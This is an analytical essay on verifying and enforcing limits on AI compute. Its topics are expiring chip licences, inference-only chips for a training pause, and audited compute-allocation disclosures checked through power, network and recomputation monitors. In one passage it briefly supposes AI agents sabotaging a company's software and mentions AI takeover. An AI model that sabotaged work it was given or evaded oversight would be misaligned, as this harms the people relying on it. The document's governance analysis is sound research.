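Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable off-switch for chips is a permission that expires. The chip checks a signed licence with an expiry date, and if no valid renewal arrives, it stops or falls back to a restricted mode. During a halt, an owner could block a stop signal by cutting the chip's cables, but this would also block renewals, so the licence would still run out.

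The length of the licence determines how fast an authority can act. In the earlier example of a forbidden 58-day run, a developer with 90-day licences who started just after a renewal could finish even if the authorities discovered the run on the first day. With seven-day licences, the authorities could stop it within a week, or 12% of its length. Short licences make failures of the licensing service more dangerous, but chips with seven-day licences could renew every day and still have at least six days left if the service went down. The chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

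In a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and colleagues propose building this function into a broader design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, simpler "guarantee processor". Everything going in or out would pass through this processor. It could count operations, combine its counts with those of other chips, and certify that a model took less compute than a set limit without revealing the exact amount. It could also stop a run that exceeded the limit.

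The same processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them. Stolen weights would then be useless on other chips, which would address one of the main weaknesses of a late halt. Encryption would not prevent every kind of misuse, because a chip used to find software flaws cannot distinguish a user who wants to repair them from one who wants to exploit them.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the secret keys. The chip could also destroy itself by blowing microscopic fuses. The enclosure is difficult to build because it has to withstand attempts by a government laboratory with plenty of time to open it, while letting out about 700 watts of heat from a chip such as the H100. If the fuses were enabled, a false alarm would destroy hardware worth about $30,000.

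### Who signs the licences

Whoever signs the licences can decide who may use advanced chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global licensing system would have significant potential for abuse, and suggest requiring signatures from several states. They consider letting any one of a group of governments issue a licence, or requiring a majority or all of them to sign.

If only the United States and China hold keys and one signature is enough to issue a licence, each can license its own cheating. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's data centres by refusing. A larger group allows a compromise. If five states each hold a key and any three can issue a licence, no single state can license itself or block everyone else. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that thieves get at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single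 key. However, the United States and China may well refuse an arrangement in which the other three states could outvote them.

The signing rules must also cover updates to the guarantee processor's software, since anyone who can replace that software can remove the licence check. Petrie and colleagues would require the key states, or a large majority of all participants, to sign each update. A powerful state could not then leave the agreement overnight, but could still leave gradually by making new chips without the enclosure.

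They estimate that such an agreement would be stable if a cheat had no more than a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. In a simplified calculation where the agreement is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost no gain. But if winning is worth 10, with the same risk of catastrophe, cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of victory is above about 11%. A very large prize therefore undermines the agreement, as it does deterrence.

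### Hijacking the off-switch

An attacker could use the licence system against its users by blocking renewals or getting harmful software into an official update. Sharing the keys among several signers helps against the second attack, but not if they all approve an update with a flaw that none of them noticed. Millions of identical chips would then have the same flaw, so the single point of failure that Nvidia warned about is still a serious concern.

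The flexHEG design has some protection against this. The guarantee processor's plans would be public, and the tamper sensors would be separate from it so that nobody could trigger them remotely. After a licence expired, a chip could still do a basic set of permitted work, such as jobs on small clusters, so a hospital's scanner could keep working during a dispute over training runs. States could also use flexHEGs only to verify claims, not to disable chips. This is probably the better starting point between rivals, although they would then need another way to stop a state that cheated.

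Each country would also want to know that the other had not tampered with the chips at the factory. Inspectors could take apart a random sample, which would destroy those chips. If 1% of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

### Readiness and the chips already sold

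Attestation is the most mature of these tools. In early 2025 it did not cover work spread across several Nvidia chips, but Intel's service now does. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described Nvidia's efforts to extend attestation to whole racks. Nvidia's software is now closer to the built-in location tracking that Barnett and colleagues found missing in 2025, but it still depends on a program that the customer installs.

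FlexHEGs are much further from being ready to use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler offline licensing in the meantime. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the enclosure and the verification methods to take several years and early versions to compromise on security.

Most chips already in use will never have a purpose-built enclosure, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding hardware and changing firmware or software. The network card that connects a server to the others could act as the server's guarantee processor, while locks, seals and cameras protected the machine. If the sensors detected an intruder, the server could wipe its memory and the code it needs to start up. This would be a useful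 stopgap in data centres whose owners cooperate and admit inspectors, but the owner of a smuggled chip would never install it.

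## Replacing training chips with chips that only run approved models

A chip with a valid licence can still train a frontier model. In a working paper from early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed replacing such chips through a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing models, but training better ones would be impractical for perhaps ten years.

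Two of the authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. They also defended it with a third author, the economist Barry Eichengreen, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. It has four main steps:

1. The United States and China, and preferably other countries, stop the production of training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells to data centres.
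2. Governments register the existing chips and check that nobody uses them to train frontier models.
3. Factories start making inference-only chips.
4. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.

A company that has only promised not to train can start again the same day, whereas a company whose training chips have been replaced would first have to get new training chips made.

### What training needs and inference does not

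Training repeats the same cycle many times. The chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and measure the error in its predictions. They work backwards through the model to calculate how a change in each weight would affect that error (the backward pass). Finally, they pool the results across the cluster and adjust the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass and does not change the weights.

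As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and the backward pass takes another four. Training also needs more memory than inference. One common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections, while inference uses two bytes or fewer. A model with a trillion weights needs about 16 terabytes for training, plus room for intermediate results, but only 2 terabytes or less to hold its weights during inference.

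It is hard to use these differences to design a chip that runs models but cannot train them, because both jobs consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications. AI Central's *Cerebras* explains that a model writes its answer one token at a time, so memory speed matters more than raw computing power. A chip with very fast memory and little computing power could do this step well, but it would be slow to process the user's prompt, which the model has to read first. The model reads the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic, as training does.

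The industry has so far responded by pairing two kinds of chip. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia bought Groq's inference unit for $20 billion in December 2025 and now pairs its own chips, which read the prompt, with Groq's, which write the answer. AMD and Cerebras announced a similar system in July 2026. These systems are built for inference, but half of each is made up of chips that can also train models. A hardwired pause would need a new kind of chip for reading prompts that is fast at the forward pass but bad at the rest of training.

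An inference-only chip could have too little memory for training, a fixed order of operations, or slow connections to other chips. Scher and Thiergart rated such chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. They warned that developers could easily repurpose some existing inference chips for training, as someone had already done with Amazon's Inferentia. Commercial designs may also be moving away from this restriction, as *Mutable Inference* (2026) concerns inference hardware for models that learn while in use.

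### Tying a chip to approved models

Removing the backward pass may not prevent training, because a few training methods don't use it. A developer can change the weights slightly at random, run the model, and keep the changes that help. This is extremely inefficient for a large model, but a developer trying to evade the rules with many legal inference chips might try it. The method would fail if the chips accepted only weights that a regulator had approved.

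The regulator could sign a fingerprint of each approved model, and the chip would check the signature before loading the weights. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit for expiring licences that engineers might adapt for this. The key for checking signatures is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it with a software update. Many small blocks spread across the chip each need their own licence, so disabling a single block would achieve very little. One calculation assumes about 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day.

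A sealed device could limit the chip further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing a "secure weight module", which would hold a model's weights, do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary and offer only a very narrow interface for inference. The module is meant to protect weights from theft, but if it had no command for changing the weights, it would also be useless for training.

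A manufacturer can prevent a chip from running other models by building one model's weights permanently into the silicon. Most other ways of binding a model to hardware are less helpful for this purpose. The flexHEG design would encrypt a model's weights, and the method in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) makes weights run correctly only on a chip with a matching physical fingerprint, but neither stops a chip from running a different model.

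*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such method, which encodes the weights in the layout of the chip's metal wires. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, which makes inference cheaper, but it still needs some ordinary memory for the conversation so far. Model-specific chips already exist, but they are a poor investment when a better model appears every few months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect a pause to make them more attractive, since the approved models would stay current for years.

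However, nobody can correct a model built into silicon. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that hardwired chips may be difficult to recall quickly or modify in the field. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, operators of ordinary chips could load a repaired version, while owners of hardwired chips would have to replace them or rely on outside filters. Chips that run only signed weights are probably the better choice as long as developers keep finding unexpected behavior in their models, even though a signature check is easier to bypass than a hardwired model is to alter.

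### The supply chain as a point of control

The plan relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the mirrors in those machines come from one German company, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, according to PauseAI's *building the pause button*. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places.

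EUV machines are easier to trace than chips because they are far more expensive. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* compares the sale of a $400 million EUV machine with the sale of a $40,000 chip. Anyone who wanted to build a rival machine would first need cutting-edge lasers and optics, and governments could watch the suppliers and specialists in both fields.

But the factories already have many of these machines, so they could keep printing training chips even if ASML's sales stopped. The same factories make processors for phones, so governments could not simply close them. Inspectors would have to check which designs each factory prints and test samples of the finished chips for hidden training functions. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that governments would have to monitor chip production strictly.

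Keeping the factories open also makes the pause easier to end. If the agreement collapsed, they could go back to making training chips far sooner than anyone could build new factories. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes dismantling the most advanced factories, which would remove this option but would also mean losing the inference chips that make the hardwired pause easier to accept.

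China is the main gap in the supply-chain argument. It cannot buy EUV machines, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips with older machines, though many of the chips are defective. Huawei's shipments show that even restricted production can be large. Fithian acknowledges that imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement. The paper studies only a pause that both countries want, provided each can verify the other's compliance.

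### How large a secret project would have to be

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a current frontier model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The data centre it used is larger than Central Park. To go significantly beyond Astra, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

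At 100,000 chips for five months, Astra took about 500,000 chip-months. A thousand hidden chips of the same kind would need more than 40 years to match it. That is very reassuring at the start of a pause, but better algorithms would reduce the figure every year. If the compute needed falls by a fraction r each year, then after t years a cheat needs

500,000 × (1 − r)^t chip-months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
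|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 256,000 | 164,000 | 54,000 |
| 50% | 62,500 | 15,600 | 490 |
| Two-thirds | 18,500 | 2,100 | 8 |

The last row uses the estimate that the MIRI treaty's drafters cite. At that rate, after five years a thousand chips could match Astra in about two months, and after ten years in about six hours. At 50% a year, 100 chips could match it in about five months by the end of the decade, and intelligence services would probably struggle to find so few. Only at the rate in the first row would a secret project have to be large enough to be conspicuous throughout the decade.

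A pause might well slow the improvement, because researchers could no longer test ideas on huge clusters. Surpassing Astra would also take more than matching it. But existing models could help researchers look for better algorithms, and small experiments would be hard to prevent. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as gains in training efficiency, and that cheating could become easier to hide as algorithms improve. Firmly promising ten years therefore looks too confident, and three to five years seems much safer.

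*Is a pause enforceable? New paper out* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. The paper it announces, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), does not analyze consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. These would start to matter if the figures in the last row proved right.

The hardwired pause does have an advantage over a pause that leaves chip production alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing while everyone complies, a country that secretly resumes training needs less time to match the most advanced models from before the pause. Replacing the chips would reverse that growth, so a country that cheated would have less hardware to train on each year, even as it learned to use that hardware better.

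### Retiring the existing chips

If 10% of the old chips broke down or went out of use each year, 59% would remain after five years and 35% after ten, so governments would have to order their removal. Owners would resist until they had replacements. Replacements may take one to four years to develop, and factories would then need time to produce them in bulk, so the pause would depend on other checks during its first few years.

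Fithian says inspectors can verify that owners have set up training-capable chips in a way that makes training hard, though he concedes the tools will take time to become reliable. In the meantime, a simpler rule would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses this option for American companies. It needs no new chips, but the companies would still own everything they need to resume training.

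Fithian relies on paperwork to compile the chip register. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction. This is a good way to find chips that honest companies own, but it would not reveal chips that smugglers have sold through shell companies or that a government has hidden for itself. Smuggled H100s in China are a serious problem because a million of them, the upper end of MIRI's estimate, might be enough for another Astra. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete chip census.

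### Reinforcement learning and progress without training

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Making the attempts is inference. If a developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, a model with N weights needs 20N operations for generation and 6N for training, so 77% of the work is inference. If a whole Astra-sized run worked this way, a developer breaking the rules could do most of it on legal inference chips and would need hidden training chips for only about 115,000 of the 500,000 chip-months.

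Chips that run only approved models can't be used to train a model directly, because every training update produces new weights that no regulator has signed. But someone could still cheat by having an approved model solve thousands of problems, then using a small hidden cluster to train a different model on the best answers. Inspectors would have to look for customers who use suspiciously large amounts of inference, so even a pause enforced by hardware would require some monitoring of use.

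A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if users give it better tools, let it reason for longer, or run thousands of copies together. Cheap inference chips would encourage all of this. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns more broadly that rules aimed at large initial training runs weaken if progress comes from elsewhere. Holliday claims only that the chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through training new models, whether people or AI systems do the training.

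The plan works best if the models it freezes in place are safe enough to use widely. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor inference too, either by detecting forbidden work or by verifying that chips run only approved models. They would also have to move small clusters that can run the dangerous models into monitored data centres. An early pause would therefore need much less surveillance than a late one.

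### The risk of going first

A country that stops training before its rival may lose its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up could take longer than the current lead because followers learn from the leader's models and published methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely.

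Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while to encourage China to join. On these estimates, a pause of a few months seems reasonable. Retiring its chips without China would be much riskier, since the United States could not quickly replace them if China refused to join. The two countries could instead retire their chips in matched batches, with inspectors confirming each batch before the next.

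Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that cooperation can last because the two countries are in a repeated game, where a short-term gain from cheating may cost more in the long run. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 1, a government values next year at a fraction d of this year, and cheating brings a single gain G before the agreement collapses and is worth nothing. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/(1 − d), so the government complies if

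d ≥ 1 − 1/G.

If G is 3, a country must value next year at two-thirds of this year or more. If G is 100, it must value next year at 99% of this year or more. That requires a lot of patience from politicians, and the paper raises the concern that policymakers may not have it. The argument fails completely if the first country to build ASI can permanently dominate the other, because the game would then end.

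For a pause to hold, companies must also be able to punish cheating. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and the threat that both will race later can persuade them to hold back now. Replacing training chips would make that threat slower to carry out, because the victim of cheating would need new ones before it could race. The cheater would also be short of training chips, so its advantage would depend on how many it had hidden.

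Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that any treaty would hold, arguing that American security guarantees did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday instead conclude from nuclear history that an agreement is worth trying. If both superpowers wanted a pause, it would have some of the backing that Free Beacon considers decisive, but only while they both still wanted it.

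### Research sites and the economic cost

Ending all work on training-capable chips would also hold back useful science. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use such chips for declared, transparent work. Their size matters because a host government might seize one. Matching Astra with 5,000 chips would take more than eight years using today's methods. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after five years it would take less than two weeks, so the preserves would have to shrink as algorithms improved.

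Fithian and Holliday argue that the hardwired pause would not crash the American economy, because companies could keep selling access to existing models. But when AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3% in a day, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One analyst still expected no material slowdown in AI companies' growth, but that forecast concerned a pause in training new models. The hardwired pause would also end production of the chips on which Nvidia has built its business. Chipmakers could sell inference chips instead, though customers whose models never change may replace their chips less often.

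The companies that lead when the pause begins could benefit most. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects whoever has the strongest model at the time of a freeze to dominate the market. Under a hardwired pause, a company six months behind might have to wait ten years to train a competing model.

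Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday share this concern and say that regulation would have to stop frontier developers from exploiting their market power. It could do so by controlling prices or by requiring developers to license approved models to any chipmaker or cloud company on equal terms. Governments would need to settle this before the pause, because each model built into silicon would increase its developer's market power.

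## Measuring what compute is used for: logs, telemetry and disclosure

A company could also keep its training chips and slow down by using fewer of them to improve its models. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way to check this, which they call a verified compute allocation disclosure. The company would record what all its chips do, publish the share of compute that goes to each kind of work, and let an outside auditor verify the figures. A company or government could then cap the share used to make AI more capable, and the company would use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research.

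The cap would cover everyday research as well as large training runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that delaying only the training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, so capabilities could jump once officials approved the next run. Rivals might also steal the unused methods.

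### From a log entry to a published total

The company first logs every workload in a database. For a research job, it records the employee responsible, the chip type, the chip-hours, the time, and the code and data. In one sample entry, a training job uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The log also links each job to any jobs or AI agents it starts, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin. For customers' work, the company records the access key, the model and the number of tokens. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

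The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. A wrong conversion ratio can distort the reported share. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips, and counts each newer chip as two H100s when it does the work of three. If the company uses 30,000 of the newer chips and no H100s for capabilities research, it reports 60,000 out of 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 20%. The true share is 90,000 out of 400,000, or 22.5%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would help outsiders notice such errors.

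Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example company before and after it reallocates its compute:

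| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **All capabilities work** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Serving customers, other traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is the difference between the two capabilities figures given for the second case. Compute for customers rises to 2.7 times its earlier level, so the company could earn back some of what the cap costs it if it finds enough buyers.

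They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of rapid progress driven by RSI, by a year. A crude calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 66% to 15% divides capabilities compute by 4.4. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, the rate that the United Nations brief gives for frontier training, the smaller share would grow back to the original amount after

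6 × log₂(66/15) ≈ 13 months.

A fixed percentage therefore gains time only once, and officials would have to keep lowering it to gain more. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.

A compute cap on American companies alone would probably shrink their lead over China but not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so losing most of its compute sets a company back fewer steps than one might expect. The think tank IFP would move resources only once automated AI research passes a threshold set in advance, whereas an immediate cap would slow research at once. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as, or slightly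 better than, making companies wait before they use new models for research.

### Which research counts

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities work if it makes AI any more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training better models, and using AI inside the company for any of these. They admit the definition has many edge cases.

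Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue against counting everything an AI company does, although that would be the simplest rule. They want companies to be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and they value public access to models because it spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do. They would still rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress, but they ignore activities that use very little compute.

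Suppose a company has 500,000 H100-equivalents, and its safety team trains a model to find mistakes in code. The team wants to catch AI agents that sabotage the company's software. But the same model could score a programming model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which would make the programming model more capable. Training the mistake-finding model takes 5,000 chips for ten days, or 1.2 million chip-hours. That is about 0.7% of the 168 million chip-hours the company has in a two-week reporting period.

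Under Dean and Larsen's definition, this is capabilities work regardless of the team's intentions. If the company's other capabilities work is at 19.5%, the job raises the total to 20.2%, and the company has to postpone something to stay under a 20% cap. The drawback of such a strict definition is that useful safety research has to compete with ordinary product improvements for the same limited compute.

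Running the finished model to monitor the company's agents is a separate workload. The company could reasonably count it as a safeguard, as long as nobody uses the model's outputs to train other models. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for whether ordinary inference feeds into training but none for monitoring, and adding one would record whether monitoring outputs are used this way.

The company might instead label the original training job as safety research. In the second column of the table, other research makes up 11% of compute, so this job would be about 6.5% of the category. If the company draws the 30 published projects in proportion to their compute, the chance of including this one at least once is

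1 − 0.935^30 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

Including disguised capabilities work in the sample isn't enough to expose it, because a reader also has to recognise it from a description the company wrote. If the chance of recognition is 20%, the overall chance of exposure falls to about 17%. Large frauds would be easier to find, since they would fill more of the sample, but a company could do a good deal of borderline work without being caught.

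The AI Futures Project suggested a way around this problem in August 2026. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and outputs it publishes, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check only that the company had published the work. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then give its discoveries to competitors. This rule would be easier to enforce than one that depends on judging each project's purpose, but publication could spread dangerous methods, so a lot would depend on the exceptions.

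### Pressure to cheat

A company gains little by misreporting its research unless a cap is in place, in which case every chip-hour it mislabels gives it an extra chip-hour for research. Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have this incentive. They worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work. Either can happen without an explicit lie if staff look for ways to lower the reported figure without doing less research.

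Customer accounts are an obvious place to hide research. Lifland warns that people could use a publicly available model for AI research and bring the results back into the company. In the example, if a tenth of the 51% of compute that serves customers were used for such research, capabilities work would take up about 25% of compute instead of 20%. An auditor could look for suspicious transcripts, but the company would have no transcripts for customers whose data it does not retain.

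Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company has strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports spending 20% on capabilities could be spending 26%, or 30% more than it reported. A company that reports 15% to comply with a 15% cap could be spending 21%, or 40% more than the limit. If it means 6% of the reported share, the company reporting 20% could be spending only 21.2%, but officials should plan for the larger error.

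The estimate assumes the extra measures are in place and work against a determined company. Companies have yet to build such a system, so the estimate has not been tested in practice. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". The figure is best treated as a target for auditors.

Measuring the percentage of a company's compute used for research also requires knowing how many chips the company uses in total. If a company perfectly logged 500,000 chips, with 20% used for research, but secretly rented another 100,000 for research, the true share would be 200,000 out of 600,000, or 33%.

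Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from frontier developers, then in a channel with greater liability, such as financial reports. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a frontier developer. Stronger penalties might lead chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies, if only to avoid signing a false statement, but would do less against a conspiracy that the leadership doesn't know about.

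Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a snapshot of that allocation, along with measures of automated research and of how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures, but by publishing them first it has shown that a company can report its compute allocation without a law requiring it.

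### Power and heat

A company writes its own logs, so auditors also need evidence it can't simply edit. Electricity meters that the auditor controls are a good check on claims that chips are idle. If a company with 500,000 chips reports 7% of them as idle, but those 35,000 chips are actually running at the 700 watts of an H100, they would draw about 25 megawatts, which would be hard to explain as idle equipment.

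Rapid changes in a chip's power draw can reveal whether it is training a model or running one, which total power does not. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a current-sensing coil to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip was updating the model's weights.

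These are impressive results for a single sensor, but a 3% error rate produces many false alarms when most chips are being used legitimately. If 200 out of 10,000 chips are secretly being used for training, and a classifier is wrong 3% of the time about each kind of chip, it will flag 194 of the chips used for training and 294 of the others. Only 40% of its alarms will be correct. Inspectors could use the classifier to choose where to look more closely, but not to prove a breach.

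The 97% figure is also for workloads that nobody had disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp made a further 680 recordings using four ways of making training look like inference. Disguised training is the more important test for a pacing rule, because a cheating company controls the software on its own chips. Kimpson's monitor flags anything unlike permitted work, so it does not need to recognise every disguise in advance, but its accuracy is limited by the recordings it is trained on.

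One meter could monitor a whole data centre for training, which would be cheaper than fitting a sensor to every chip. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same steps together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts in step, the total varies by 1 megawatt. If they vary independently, as they might when handling requests from unrelated customers, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically varies by only 100 × √10,000 watts, or 10 kilowatts.

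*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training from the regular rise and fall in power use that repeated training steps cause. Because the steps vary slightly in length, the detector follows the most likely path of a slowly drifting frequency. The method was tested only on simulated power traces, so real data centres could be harder to monitor. Small training runs would also be harder to detect. A company could hide the rhythm with batteries or filler calculations, and might have an innocent reason to do so, because large power swings can strain the electricity grid.

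Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the temperature and flow of the cooling water give a second estimate of total electricity use, which could expose a tampered meter. But water and metal warm up slowly, which blurs rapid changes in power use. Heat measurements can therefore show whether a data hall is busy or idle, but probably not whether it is running training or inference.

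Even a perfect training detector could not verify the 20% figure, because the cap depends on the purpose of the work. Training a safety monitor may be exempt, while inference that produces training data counts towards the cap. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that developers can use large amounts of inference either to serve customers or as part of a training programme. The chips may do almost the same calculations in both cases.

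### Network traffic and changes in memory

Network traffic can reveal some of what power measurements miss. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists three possible signs of frontier training: the number of chips, steady use near their peak, and the pattern of communication between them. Inspectors could measure these at the chips or at the network switches that connect them.

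During training, groups of chips pool their corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, one full set takes 2 terabytes, whereas the text of a 1,000-token answer takes a few kilobytes. Large transfers between groups are therefore a strong sign of training, although developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often. Training a small model may need no traffic outside a single server, in which case monitoring network switches would not detect it.

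Traffic measurements also help distinguish serving customers from internal use, because answers to customers leave the data centre. This helps check the largest item in the example disclosure. The measurements would not expose a contractor who receives answers as a normal customer and passes them back to the company's researchers.

A more direct test for training is whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop such a test within about three years. They were more sceptical of using the precision of a chip's numbers to distinguish training from inference. Developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs higher precision than inference.

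### Recomputing a sample

Auditors can also rerun some of the declared work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system much like the Oxford design for treaties, in which inspectors see only the result of a test, not the underlying data. Network taps collect evidence of what the chips did. The inspector later picks a random sample of that work, and several different computers can repeat the calculation.

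If 5% of the declared compute is false and the inspector samples in proportion to compute, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. For a long training run, the inspector may only need to rerun a few steps. But rerunning an honest job can give slightly different results, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore need either software that always gives the same result or a tolerance for small differences, and a cheat could try to exploit that tolerance.

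An auditor can use recomputation to confirm that the declared model, code and data produced the declared result. This is much stronger evidence than a power reading, and the code may also help the auditor judge the job's purpose. But recomputation cannot settle an ambiguous case like the code-checking model, because even an honest description of that job can be interpreted in two ways.

A sample of declared work does not include work that the company left out, so the same system also uses resource accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. If a cluster had 240,000 chip-hours available and reruns suggest that the declared work needed 200,000, the company has to explain the other 40,000. It might say that the chips were idle, which power readings could test, or that the software was inefficient, which further reruns on the company's own machines could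 test.

### How fast a breach would come to light

Reports every two weeks leave time for a large breach. If the company with 500,000 chips raised the share used for capabilities work from 20% back to 66%, it would have another 230,000 chips for that work. At the rate used in the first worked example, these could do about 1.1×10^26 FLOP in two weeks, slightly more than the whole forbidden run in that example. Power and network monitors could raise an alarm much sooner, but somebody would still have to investigate it. Under a voluntary cap, the auditor could report the breach but not stop the work.

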